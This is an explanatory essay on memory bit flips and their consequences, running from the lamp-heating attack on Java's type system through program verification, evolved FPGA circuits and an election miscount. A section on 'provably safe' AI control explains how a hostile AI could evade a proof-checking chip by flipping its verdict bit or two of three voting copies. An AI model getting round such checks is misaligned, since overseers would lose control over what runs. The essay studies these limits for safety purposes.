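Bursts also make failures harder to predict. At Google, 65% to 80% of uncorrectable errors followed a corrected error in the same month. But Gu, Gu and colleagues studied over 80,000 high-bandwidth memories (stacks of DRAM used with AI processors) and found that predictions based on past errors were ineffective because so many errors arrived in bursts.

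Larger memories also have more errors. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* that uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on Nvidia's H100 GPU as on the older A100. Most of the increase comes from capacity, since the H100 has 96 gigabytes of memory and the A100 has 40. Per gigabyte, the H100's rate was only about a third higher. At the H100's measured rate, a cluster of 10,000 would have an uncorrectable error about every nine hours, but that rate is based on only 24 errors.

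Most personal computers lack error correction, so their memory errors go uncounted until something breaks. In March 2026, Gabriele Svelto, an engineer at Mozilla, reported on about 470,000 Firefox browser crashes from one week. Software flagged about 25,000 of them, or 5%, as possible bit flips, and Svelto estimated that the true share was up to 10%. A memory test that ran for at most three seconds after a crash found one real hardware fault for every two crashes flagged. The test writes patterns to memory and reads them back, so it could not have found a flip left by a passing particle. Many of these flips therefore came from defective hardware. The reports are anonymous and voluntary, and faulty machines crash more often, so the figures don't show what share of computers have bad memory.

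### How a lamp broke Java's type system

Heat can also flip bits, because a hot memory cell leaks charge faster and may lose its value before the next refresh. Govindavajhala and Appel used this effect to take control of the Java virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs. The virtual machine lets untrusted programs share memory with trusted code, so it checks every program before running it. Each variable's type determines what kind of object the variable may point to and what the program may do with that object. Researchers had proved that a program that passes the check cannot reach the trusted code's private data, assuming the hardware executes instructions correctly.

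The attack program passes the check. It creates one object of type A at address x and fills the rest of the available memory with objects of type B. Almost every field in the B objects is a pointer of type A that contains x. The A object has a field called b, which points to a B object. The program then reads all the copies of x repeatedly until one has changed.

Suppose a flip has turned one copy of x into a different address, x′. When the program uses the damaged pointer to read field b, the computer reads the word at a fixed distance from x′. That word should be a pointer to a B object, but it is almost certainly another copy of x, because copies of x fill the memory. The program now has a variable of type B that points to the A object, which the type system is supposed to prevent.

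This is enough to take over the virtual machine. One word in the object is an integer under type A and a pointer under type B, so the program can write any number there as an integer and then use it as an address. For example, to change the word at address 5,000, it stores 4,976, treats it as a pointer to an object, and writes to the field 24 bytes into that object. It can change the settings that keep it from reading the user's files in the same way.

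Most single-bit flips in the pointer x work because the program fills the memory around the A object it points to with B objects. Each object is about 1,024 (2^10) bytes, so flipping any of bits 10 to 27 usually moves the pointer from the start of the A object to the start of a B object.

| Bit flipped in a 32-bit pointer | Where the pointer leads | Useful to the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | An address that is not the start of a word | No |
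| 2 to 9 | Inside the A object or next to it | Usually |
| 10 to 27 | The start of a B object | Usually |
| 28 to 31 | Outside the program's objects | No |

An attacker can therefore use 26 of the 32 bits, or 81%. On a machine with one gigabyte of memory, these pointers filled about 86% of the virtual machine's memory. Multiplying the two shares shows that 70% of single-bit flips in that memory would let the attacker take control. An earlier study had found that a random flip in the code of an existing program, ssh, compromised its security only about 0.1% of the time. The rate is much higher here because the attacker writes the program.

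Govindavajhala and Appel first tested the attack by using software to flip random bits anywhere in a computer's memory, including parts the attacking program did not control. On IBM's virtual machine, the program took control in 998 of 3,032 trials (33%), close to the predicted 32%. On Sun's, it succeeded in 112 of 292 trials. Some of the other flips crashed the machine, but if bits kept flipping, the attacker had about a 71% chance of succeeding before a crash.

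To produce real errors, the researchers opened a desktop computer and placed a 50-watt spotlight bulb about two centimetres from the memory chips. Too much heat caused so many errors that the operating system crashed and damaged its own files on the disk. By controlling the lamp more finely, they produced isolated errors between 80 and 100°C. The attack then succeeded against both virtual machines after about a minute of heating. In about 15 attempts on IBM's virtual machine, the success rate was roughly the predicted 71%.

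A real attacker would usually have to heat the computer from outside, and might break something else first. Lemos (2003) reported in *New hacking tool sees the light* that the need for physical access made the attack a small threat to PCs and servers but a more serious one to smart cards, whose holders could use it to steal the data inside. An attacker without physical access could hide the program in a popular application and wait for natural errors. Govindavajhala and Appel expected a single desktop to take several months to produce one, so the application would need to run on many machines.

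Error-correcting memory is a good defence, and Govindavajhala and Appel estimated that it would add about 3% to the price of a PC. To get past the usual code, an attacker would need to flip at least three bits in the same word without first causing smaller errors that reveal the attack. This is extremely unlikely when errors are rare and random. To guard against errors that an attacker causes with heat or by other means, they recommended that computers also log corrected errors and shut down, or at least stop running untrusted programs, when several occur close together.

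## What a proof about a program says about a machine, from 1985

The theorem about Java was correct, but it relied on an assumption about the hardware that became false when Govindavajhala and Appel heated the memory with a lamp. By then, computer scientists and philosophers had been arguing for almost twenty years about how much such assumptions weaken a proof.

The argument was about program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a formal description of what it should do. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) traces the practice to Alan Turing, who proved a small program correct in 1948. By 1985 the US Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on it, but researchers could verify programs of only a few hundred lines.

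### The moon over Greenland

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asked whether proving the program correct could have prevented a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. The system's designers had not thought of the moon. If they had written a specification, it would probably have left out the moon too, and the program could have met it and still raised the false alarm.

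A proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification, but the specification may not express what its author wanted. In Smith's example, the specification is to find two numbers whose product is C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, when the author was hoping for 2 and 7. If the author rules out 1, the program can still return −1 and −14. Because the proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree, Smith thought that computer scientists should call the result "relative consistency" rather than "correctness".

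Smith's main objection was that both descriptions rest on a model, and no theory connects the model to the world. In the commuting diagram, a proof can show that the rule C satisfies a specification, but not that the physical process H follows C. A simulation cannot show this either, because programmers build it from the same model. Smith concluded that a proof can supplement, but not replace, experience with a program in its real setting. He was not especially worried about hardware, which he called "by far the easiest" level to get right.

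### Fetzer's claim and the replies

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer applied a similar argument to the computer itself. An algorithm is a logical structure, so mathematicians can prove things about it. A running program is a physical cause of physical events, and people can learn what it will do only from experience, which never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

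One of Fetzer's targets was Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that one can deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quoted this remark without Hoare's qualification "in any given environment", and a reader objected. Barwise replied that the missing words did not settle the matter, because "environment" could mean either a computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical object that represents them. Fetzer's argument applies only to the physical surroundings.

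Ten verification researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter printed in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They accused him of attacking a goal that nobody had published. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had published it. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is inconclusive. The two sides agreed more than their tone suggests. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, later wrote in a column quoted by egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", almost exactly Smith's view.

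In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) briefly refuted the claim that verification is impossible. A specification logically equivalent to "true" permits every behaviour, so a one-step proof shows that any real program meets it. This refutes the claim as worded, but only because the specification rules nothing out. If a specification forbids even one output, verification requires evidence that the machine will not produce that output.

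A better reply is to accept that the proof is conditional and defend the condition. Barwise describes a letter in which the verification researchers Bevier, Smith and Young argued that a physical AND gate behaves so much like the corresponding logical function that the difference hardly matters. They wrote that denying any relation between the two would mean denying that physical science is possible. Barwise treated verification as applied mathematics, in which a theorem about a model is true of the real thing to the extent that the model fits, and people can test the fit and revise the model. He thought computers were better suited to this than most subjects because people build them and understand them fairly well, but he considered users and surroundings much harder to model.

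Numbers make this reply more concrete. Suppose a proof shows that a program gives the right answer whenever no hardware fault occurs. Then

probability of a wrong answer ≤ probability of a hardware fault

If a computer has ten memory chips without error correction, and each chip has 72 faults per billion hours, the lower of the two rates that Beigi and colleagues reported, the chance of a memory fault during a ten-hour run is about 7 in a million. Memory faults therefore spoil the answer at most that often. Ordinary testing could not support such a figure, because an untested input might trigger a bug. But a complete bound would need a rate for every kind of fault, and no measured rate applies once an attacker can cause faults deliberately.

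### Carrying the proof down to the gates

Verification researchers also answered Fetzer by extending their proofs to more of the machine. In 1989, Bevier, Young and colleagues at Computational Logic, a company in Texas, published a "stack" of proofs that ran from a small programming language through an assembly language to the gates of a processor. Each proof establishes an assumption that the one above it needs. For example, a proof about a compiler assumes that the processor follows its instruction set. If a second proof shows that an arrangement of gates follows that instruction set, the two together assume only that the transistors behave as gates, which still has to be established by experiment.

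The best-known verified system today is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with each other. In 2009 its developers finished a proof that its C code behaves exactly as specified, and they have since extended the proof to the binary code for some processors. According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional error in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including code that depends on assumptions about the hardware.

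seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions. The table matches each one with physical faults that would violate it. Spectre and Meltdown, in the last row, are attacks from 2018 that recover secrets through a processor's timing.

| Assumption | What must be true | What would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines of handwritten code (on ARM processors) are correct | A programming error, rather than a physical fault |
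| Hardware | The hardware matches the formal model, runs within its operating conditions and is free from tampering | Particle strikes, overheated memory, Rowhammer, a processor that silently miscalculates |
| Hardware management | Caches and the store of recent address translations do not affect the kernel's behaviour | A bit flip in either one |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel and leave it in a correct initial state | A bit flip during loading |
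| Virtual memory | Memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs | Rowhammer, if it changes the tables that translate addresses |
| Direct memory access | No other device overwrites the kernel | A bit flip in the address to which a device writes |
| Side channels (for confidentiality only) | The model includes every channel through which information can escape | Spectre, Meltdown and other timing leaks |

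Most faults that produce wrong results violate the hardware assumption, which is so broad that it does little to help an engineer decide which faults to prepare for. The developers state that the proof's predictions do not apply if a cosmic ray changes memory. They also say that the side-channel assumption is false, since their hardware model leaves out some channels, including timing. Still, they argue that the list of assumptions is useful because it replaces many thousands of lines of code with a few specific things to check.

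### Proofs that allow for a fault

Another approach is to include hardware faults in the theorem. In *Static Typing for a Faulty Lambda Calculus* (2006), Walker, Mackey and colleagues defined a small programming language, λzap, in which the machine may replace one value with any other at any moment. They assumed that this happens at most once during a run, and protected programs by doing each calculation three times and taking a majority vote.

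Suppose a program sets x to 2, calculates y = x + x and prints y. The protected version makes three copies of x, adds each copy to itself and prints the majority result. The table shows what happens after various faults.

| Fault | Three results | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| One copy of x becomes 7 | 4, 14, 4 | 4 |
| Two copies become 7 | 4, 14, 14 | 14 |
| One copy becomes 7 and another becomes 5 | 4, 14, 10 | None, because there is no majority |
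| x becomes 7 after the compiler has merged the copies | 14, 14, 14 | 14 |

The last row comes from a real problem. Compilers often save time by doing repeated calculations only once. In an early version of SWIFT, a fault-tolerant compiler, this optimization and others removed all the protective copies. The merged program still prints 4 when nothing goes wrong, so ordinary tests do not reveal the mistake.

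λzap's type system catches it by labelling the copies red, green and blue. A program may add only values of the same colour, and each vote needs one value of each colour. A fault in a red value can therefore spread to other red values, but the green and blue ones outvote it. In the merged program, a single value would have to be all three colours, so the type checker rejects the program.

Walker and colleagues proved that one fault cannot change the output of a program that passes this check, provided that all three values agree at every vote when there is no fault. The type checker establishes only that the copies are independent, so the compiler has to ensure that the values agree. The theorem does not cover a second fault, although the authors note that 2k + 1 copies would tolerate k faults. It also assumes that voting and printing are one indivisible step. Conventional machines generally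 do not provide such a step, so a fault between the vote and the printing could change the output.

The language also relies on error-correcting codes to handle faults in main memory. Walker and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover attacks like the one on Java, because the lamp flipped bits in main memory, often more than one. They nevertheless wrote that their protections would defeat such attacks. Protecting against errors inside the processor adds fairly little running time. SWIFT-R, a very similar compiler technique, slowed a set of benchmark programs by an average of 36%, although it did most of their calculations three times.

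### Proofs as a way to control AI

Interest in the physical assumptions returned with proposals to make AI safe by proof. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control of an AI that is more intelligent than people, because no intelligence can prove a false theorem. In their scheme, an AI writes a program together with a proof that the program meets a safety specification. Special chips check the proof and refuse to run the program if the proof fails. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could use the program without trusting the AI that wrote it. They would still have to trust the chips, and Tegmark and Omohundro assume that "extremely reliable hardware" for checking proofs is available. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) presents a related framework in which a verifier uses a mathematical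 model of the world to prove that an AI system meets a safety specification.

Critics focus on that model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, since its supporters now have to show that the model matches the world closely enough. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to rule out failures caused by bugs in the landing software, but the tool could not rule out a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

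*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a broader objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. The history of memory errors suggests a more ordinary danger, that a model may omit physics that is already known. Physicists had understood alpha particles for decades before 1978, but chip designers had left them out of their model.

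Such omissions are more serious when there is an adversary, and Tegmark and Omohundro want their designs to withstand a hostile AI. Suppose a chip stores the result of its proof check as one bit, with 1 meaning "run the program" and 0 meaning "refuse". An AI that could flip this bit could run a rejected program without having to prove anything false. If the chip stored three copies and took a majority vote, the AI would only have to flip two of them.

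Supporters reply that some of these objections exaggerate how much has to be modelled. A commenter on Dickson's essay points out that nobody has to simulate a whole human body to build a DNA synthesizer that cannot make certain listed pathogens. Engineers can also design hardware to be easy to verify, and include physical attacks in their model of the adversary. Omohundro agrees that a weakness at one level can spread to others, and wants a formal model and a proof for each level. Researchers have begun to do this for some known leaks. They have written contracts that specify what a processor may reveal through speculative execution, and have used automated tools to check models of Rowhammer defences.

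## Evolved circuits that used the physics of the chip, from 1995

Engineers normally connect gates only in ways whose behavior they can predict from a model, and avoid everything else the transistors might do. In *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources* (1995), Adrian Thompson proposed letting an evolutionary algorithm design circuits without such a model. A computer generates random strings of bits, each describing a circuit, and scores each circuit on a task. It then copies, mixes and randomly alters the better strings to make the next generation.

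The score can come from a simulation or from a real chip. Researchers call the second method intrinsic hardware evolution. A circuit scored on a real chip can use any physical property of the silicon, including properties that no simulation contains. Thompson argued that this, rather than speed, was the method's main advantage.

Thompson's early circuits had to produce slow behaviour from very fast gates. In *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, Layzell (1998) describes an oscillator that Thompson evolved in a simulation of 100 gates. Each gate had a delay of about a nanosecond, but the circuit's output repeated only once every 250,000 nanoseconds, or 4,000 times a second. The circuit combined two fast oscillations of almost equal frequency, which drifted in and out of step. For example, signals at 100,000,000 and 100,004,000 cycles a second come back into step 4,000 times a second. Thompson could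 discover this because he could inspect every signal in the simulation.

### A tone detector without a clock

Thompson's best-known circuit evolved on a real chip, and nobody has fully explained it. He presented it at a conference in 1996, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is a type of chip whose circuits a user can change by writing bits to its memory. It had a grid of 64 × 64 cells. Each cell computed a simple logical function of signals from its four neighbours, and could send either the result or one of the incoming signals out in each direction.

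The experiment used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, with one input and one output. Each cell took 18 bits to configure, so a string of 1,800 bits described the whole circuit. There are about 10^542 such strings. None could damage the chip, so the computer could try any of them.

The task was to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave (1,000 cycles a second) from a 10 kHz one. The output should stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. This is easy for a circuit that has a clock, or a capacitor and resistor, to time each cycle, but Thompson provided neither. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds, and many people thought the task was impossible.

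The algorithm started with 50 random strings. In each generation it kept the best one unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, so that the best circuit had, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. It combined two parents 70% of the time and then flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

To score a circuit, the computer played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. An analog integrator, a circuit that adds up a voltage over time, measured the output during each tone. If S₁ is the total of the readings for the 1 kHz tones and S₁₀ the total for the 10 kHz tones, then

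score ∝ |k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀|

The constants k₁ and k₂ correct for the integrator's slightly different response to the two tones. A plain wire from input to output is useless for this task, because its output is high half the time at either frequency. But Thompson's values for the constants imply that a wire's reading was about 0.7% higher at 1 kHz. When both constants were 1, this difference gave wires a small positive score and the population got stuck on them, so Thompson set the constants to make a wire score zero. Earlier attempts, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, had failed because they gave no credit for small improvements.

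Thompson watched the best circuit's output on an oscilloscope as the population evolved.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Always 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | A copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high parts |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 volts for 1 kHz only |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with irregular waveforms |
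| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches at 10 kHz |
| 3,500 | Correct for both tones, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | No spikes |

The output reversed between generations 1,400 and 2,800, but this did not lower the score, which ignores the sign of the difference. Thompson ran the algorithm to generation 5,000 and saw no further change. Each test took about five seconds, so the 250,000 tests took two to three weeks.

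The ripple at generation 220 was faster than the chip could switch between 0 and 1, so it must have been a small oscillation around a voltage just below the normal high level. A logic gate is an amplifier strong enough to push its output to either extreme under normal conditions, and digital designers follow rules that keep it at those extremes. The algorithm did not have to follow these rules, and the score measured only the average output voltage, so circuits that used the voltages in between could score well.

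### Cells that mattered without being connected

To find out which parts of the final circuit contributed to its behavior, Thompson first traced every path by which a cell could affect the output. About half of the cells and wires had such a path. A program then picked cells at random and fixed each one's output at 0 or 1, leaving it fixed if the score did not fall. Some cells had effects too small for the program to detect, so Thompson also watched the oscilloscope for minutes at a time, looking for occasional spikes.

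Thompson was left with 32 cells that he could not fix at a constant value without making the circuit worse. Several had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of these in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a slight delay. Fixing another, at the bottom right, severely disrupted the circuit, although no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that these cells might affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

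Thompson also tested the circuit at different temperatures. During evolution the chip had been at about 31°C ± 5°C. At 31°C the output was steadily high for any input above 4.5 kHz and steadily low for any below 1.6 kHz, which left a wide margin around both the 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones. He then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. Both changes shifted the boundary between the frequencies. When the chip was hot, the output for 10 kHz occasionally dropped to 0 volts for a moment, and when it was cold, the output for 1 kHz occasionally jumped to 5 volts.

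When Thompson loaded the circuit onto a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations produced a perfect circuit. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best member's score fell again, but another member worked perfectly.

Popular accounts make the circuit sound more fragile than it was. It worked perfectly over a 10°C range and made small errors beyond it, but *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, says that it worked only at the laboratory's temperature. Thompson found 32 working cells on a chip much larger than ten cells by ten, and only one disconnected cell whose loss had a severe effect. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) describes 37 working cells on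 a ten-by-ten chip, and says that disabling any one of five disconnected cells destroyed the circuit's ability to tell the tones apart. The claim that the circuit failed on other chips has some basis. The 1996 paper reported a test only on another region of the same chip, but a later test on a second chip of the same type found worse performance.

### Measuring a pulse while nothing changes

In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell published a closer analysis of how the circuit distinguished the tones. A 1 kHz square wave is high for 500 microseconds at a time, and a 10 kHz wave for 50. They found that the circuit responded to the length of these high pulses, even when it received only one. The output changed only after a pulse ended, and it reached the correct level within 200 nanoseconds.

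Within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, every gate in the circuit stopped changing and stayed fixed for the rest of the pulse, over 99.9% of its length, so the circuit was not timing the pulse with gates that kept switching. It had feedback loops that could oscillate, but they passed through gates such as AND and OR, in which one input can fix the output whatever the other input does. The high input set off a chain of such gates that broke most of the loops. The only remaining loop held the output, and it was also steady.

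This is a leak in the strict sense of Horsman and colleagues' diagram, in which a physical process and a software-level rule should give the same result. Suppose the output is low and the circuit receives a pulse of either 50 or 500 microseconds. Each gate has the same value just before the short pulse ends as it does just before the long one ends, so any description that uses only 0s and 1s must predict the same output after both. But the real output went high after the short pulse and stayed low after the long one. Some physical quantity that the description leaves out must have changed with the length of the pulse.

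Thompson and Layzell checked in several ways that the circuit was inactive. Its power consumption fell to the resting level during a pulse. They routed internal signals to the outside of the chip, one at a time, and saw no activity in any loop. They built a detector from two spare cells to catch pulses too brief to see from outside, and it found none. This ruled out circulating pulses and the kind of beat that had driven Thompson's simulated oscillator. They also ruled out metastability and slow heating of the chip by its own current.

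The evolved circuit never did the task in a standard circuit simulator, even when the simulated delays and stray capacitances were varied. A version rebuilt from separate chips also failed, though it copied the way the FPGA makes its gates and approximated its delays.

The researchers could explain most of what happened after the pulse. When the input fell, loops in one part of the circuit began to oscillate in one of two patterns, depending on how long the pulse had been. Other parts used differences in the first 100 nanoseconds to set a steady output. This process depended on precise delays in a few wires, and the disconnected cells were all on or next to those wires. Changing the delays in a simulation of this part had much the same effect as disabling those cells, so the cells probably affected the circuit by slightly altering the delays.

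Thompson and Layzell did not determine what stored the length of the pulse, but they guessed that a stray capacitance somewhere in the chip slowly charged or discharged while the input was high. Their search through earlier generations supports a physical cause. The first circuit that responded to frequency had exactly the same logic diagram as its immediate ancestor, which did not respond. The mutations had changed only details that should not matter, such as the source of an input that a cell did not use. In 2002, Bird and Layzell still described the mechanism only as "possibly parasitic capacitance" in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*.

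Thompson and Layzell thought the circuit was very unlikely to work for months and then suddenly stop, because each high pulse returned every gate to a known value and so prevented errors from building up. They could conclude this without explaining the circuit's timing.

### The evolved radio

FPGAs are hard to study because test equipment can't reach most of their internal signals. Layzell therefore built the "evolvable motherboard", a board of programmable switches that can connect plug-in components in any combination. Bird and Layzell describe an experiment that used ten transistors as the components and aimed to produce a 25 kHz oscillator without a capacitor.

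Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so rewarding only oscillation gave the algorithm nothing to select. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. If a is the strength of the output and f its average frequency in hertz, the score was

a + k × (f_min ÷ f_max) × (25,000 − |25,000 − f|)

for frequencies above 60 Hz, and just a for lower ones, which kept the 50 Hz hum of the mains supply from counting as oscillation. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady signal. The measuring equipment took 20 samples over two milliseconds. It needed a signal of only about 10 millivolts, and k was set so that a steady 25 kHz signal earned 3 points for frequency.

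Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak (10 to 50 millivolts) and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The scoring formula does not account for a signal's source, so a received signal that stays near 25 kHz for two milliseconds earns almost as many points for frequency as one the circuit generates. The reward for strength also favoured amplifiers from the start.

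The copper tracks of the circuit board served as the radio receiver's aerial. They led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so even a very weak signal could affect the circuit. In many of these circuits, the output voltage also rose when someone brought a hand near, and it stayed high until the person moved away or touched something connected to earth.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the story as an attempt to evolve a "high-frequency oscillator" that produced a radio receiver instead. But the target frequency, 25 kHz, is only slightly above the range of human hearing, and half the runs did produce oscillators. Those oscillators also depended on physical details, since replacing their transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30%.

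Other circuits on the motherboard relied on equipment outside the experiment. Some earlier ones worked only while an oscilloscope was measuring them, because current flowed to earth through the instrument. Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a nearby soldering iron, even though the laboratory had good power supplies and filters. If the computer then reloaded the same circuit, the circuit worked whether the iron was on or off. But it failed if the computer set the switches in a different order, so it probably depended on charge left behind by the original sequence.

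### What a simulation leaves out

Bird and Layzell used the radio to argue that a simulation cannot, in practice, evolve a new kind of sensor. To simulate a sensor, a programmer must specify how each outside influence changes it, and will include only those that seem relevant. A simulation of the motherboard would have left out radio waves from nearby computers, because nobody expected them to matter. In their view, a new sensor can arise only in a physical device whose parts have no fixed purpose and respond to many influences.

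The only earlier example they knew of was a device that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask passed current between electrodes in a dish of iron salt solution, where threads of iron grew along the paths that carried the most current. He rewarded useful behaviour by supplying more current, which let more threads grow. After about half a day, the device could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. It had no microphone, but vibrations affected how the threads grew, and the rewards favoured threads that responded usefully.

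Some of the physical influences that programmers leave out of a simulation are easy to add. Once Layzell added the oscilloscope to a simulation as a simple resistance, the simulated circuit worked. A programmer who knew about the radio waves could add them in the same way. The tone detector is harder to simulate, because its simulation failed even with a wide range of stray capacitances. Programmers also have to notice an influence before they can add it, and in these experiments the first sign of one was usually a circuit that already used it.

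Layzell noted that simulation results are easy to analyse because the programmer knows exactly which physical effects the simulation includes. But he warned that standard simulators are accurate mainly for conventional circuits. A simulated design that uses transistors in unusual ways may therefore fail when built. Evolving circuits on real hardware avoids this problem but can produce a circuit that works only under the conditions in which it evolved.

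To fix this, Thompson proposed varying those conditions. He planned to score every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit could do well only by working on all of them. He did not promise success, because no set of tests can include every combination of conditions. The method would also lose some of its appeal, because a circuit that must work on ten chips can't rely on the peculiarities of one.

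### Revivals on newer chips

Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series soon after these experiments. The format of its bitstream, the file that configures the chip, was public, but other manufacturers kept theirs secret. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, blame this for nearly two decades without such research. Other researchers had blamed slow tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. Work could resume because programmers had reverse-engineered the bitstream format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

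Before evolving any circuits, Whitley and colleagues checked whether modern chips of the same model still differ. They loaded one hand-designed oscillator onto four chips, and its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. An algorithm that scores circuits on only one chip can therefore produce circuits that depend on that chip's timing.

They then evolved an oscillator using 96 blocks of the chip and no clock. A microcontroller scored each circuit by counting how often its output rose past 2 volts in one second, regardless of how evenly the pulses were spaced. The best circuit reached the target count, but its output stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals. When they measured it again, the count was off by up to 100 pulses a second.

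This circuit was much more fragile than Thompson's. On two of three other chips it produced no output at all, and on the third it ran at about 30 kHz. When the team heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output stopped, but it recovered as the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7°C, the circuit took several minutes to start working. The tests covered a single evolved circuit, so they don't show how fragile such circuits usually are. *BitstreamEvolution*, the team's free software, also offers two simulated modes, but its instructions recommend them only for checking that the software works.

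A year later, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeated Thompson's experiment itself. The team mapped the layout of the old Xilinx chip onto an iCE40 and evolved a circuit that distinguished tones. Loading circuits had become the main delay, taking Whitley and colleagues about 3.5 seconds per circuit. The new system could load over 130 times as many circuits a second as earlier systems.

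Newer work uses the physics of the chip for machine learning. Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits*, fixed the wiring of a random network of 100 logic elements and evolved only the function of each. Their chip can change a function in under a microsecond, and a test on 2,000 images of handwritten digits takes 0.64 milliseconds of chip time, compared with five seconds for each of Thompson's tests. The team reduced each image to 32 bits to suit their small chip. After 10,000 generations the network classified nearly 60% of the digits correctly, while a random network with a trained classifier added had classified about 31% correctly. A conventional neural network can reach about 87% on the same reduced images.

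In another test, the network had to repeat a stream of bits three steps late, which requires memory. It learned to do this perfectly in under 250 generations, despite having no memory cells. Norman-Tenazas and colleagues attribute the memory to the hardware's capacitance and the time signals take to cross it. The bits had to last only about half a microsecond, so this is much easier than timing Thompson's 500-microsecond pulses. The team avoided simulation because it would have been very slow and would probably have missed details of the hardware. They did not report whether their evolved networks work on a second chip.

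*Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) cites Thompson's work as a forerunner but keeps to the digital abstraction. It trains a neural network to configure circuits of logic gates, including circuits about 1.7 times as wide as those it was trained on. Each gate ends up with an ordinary logical function, so engineers can still formally verify the circuit. They could not do that with Thompson's detector, because a proof based on its logic diagram would wrongly show that it could not tell the two tones apart.

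## Accidents and errors blamed on a flipped bit, 2003 to 2026

A soft error leaves no damage and disappears at the next write or restart, so investigators who examine the machine afterwards may find nothing wrong with it. They have to reason from the wrong output, the causes they can rule out, and how often such flips happen.

### The extra votes in Schaerbeek

On 18 May 2003, the election results from Schaerbeek, a municipality in Brussels, gave one candidate more personal votes than the candidate's whole party list received. That is impossible, because every personal vote also counts for the list. An experts' report to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (2003) traces the error to a single polling station. Voters there had recorded their choices on magnetic cards. When officials recounted the cards, the candidate's total was 4,096 votes lower.

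In a binary counter, the 13th bit has a value of 4,096 (2^12), so changing it from 0 to 1 adds exactly 4,096 to the count. The software set its counters to 0 when the polling station opened and added the votes when it closed, and a flip at any time in between would have had the same effect. If a counter flipped from 0 to 4,096 and the software then added 300 real votes, the counter would end at 4,396.

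Only 13 of the numbers from 1 to 8,191 are powers of two, so an error of random size in that range would be a power of two about once in 630 times. The size of the error is therefore good evidence that a single bit changed, but it does not show why. A defective memory cell or some programming errors could produce the same number. The experts tested the computer's memory, closed the polling station again and simulated votes for the candidate, but could not reproduce the error. They also found no instruction in the source code that could have caused it. They concluded that the cause was very probably a spontaneous, random bit flip, and did not attribute it to cosmic rays.

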